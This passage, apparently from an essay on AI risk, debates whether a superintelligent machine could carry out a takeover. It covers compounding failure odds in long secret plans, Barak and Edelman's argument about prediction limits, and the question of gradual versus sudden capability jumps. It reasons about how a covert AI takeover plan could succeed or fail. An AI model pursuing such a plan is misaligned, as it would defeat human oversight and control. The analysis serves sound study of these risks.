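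Uncertainty also builds up over a long plan. If a plan has 20 steps and each has a 90 per cent chance of working, the whole plan has only a 12 per cent chance. If the machine can retry each failed step once, with the same chance of success, the figure rises to 82 per cent. The limits on prediction therefore matter most for plans that must stay secret, because a single failure could alert people and rule out a second attempt.

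Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman, whose argument AI Impacts discusses, doubt that a machine would have a decisive advantage even with more modest plans. They think intelligence matters most for short-term tasks. Over longer periods, they argue, nobody can predict much, and even the best planners rely on rules of thumb. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists have higher cognitive scores than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. They conclude that human leaders with specialised AI tools could compete with a superintelligence.

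AI Impacts finds this conclusion unlikely, for good reasons. Leaders may have lower scores because their jobs also require charm and other qualities, and finding the right rule of thumb is itself difficult, so a better mind might do it better. The Swedish figures also cover only humans, so they are weak evidence about a mind outside the human range.

But Barak and Edelman are right that the machine's opponents would have machines too. The philosopher William MacAskill and other critics object that Yudkowsky and Soares's argument relies on a sudden jump in capability. If progress is gradual, the first system that could attempt a takeover will face people using systems almost as capable, so its lead over unaided humans may not be decisive. If the jump is sudden, a machine could have an overwhelming advantage even if it couldn't forecast next month's weather.
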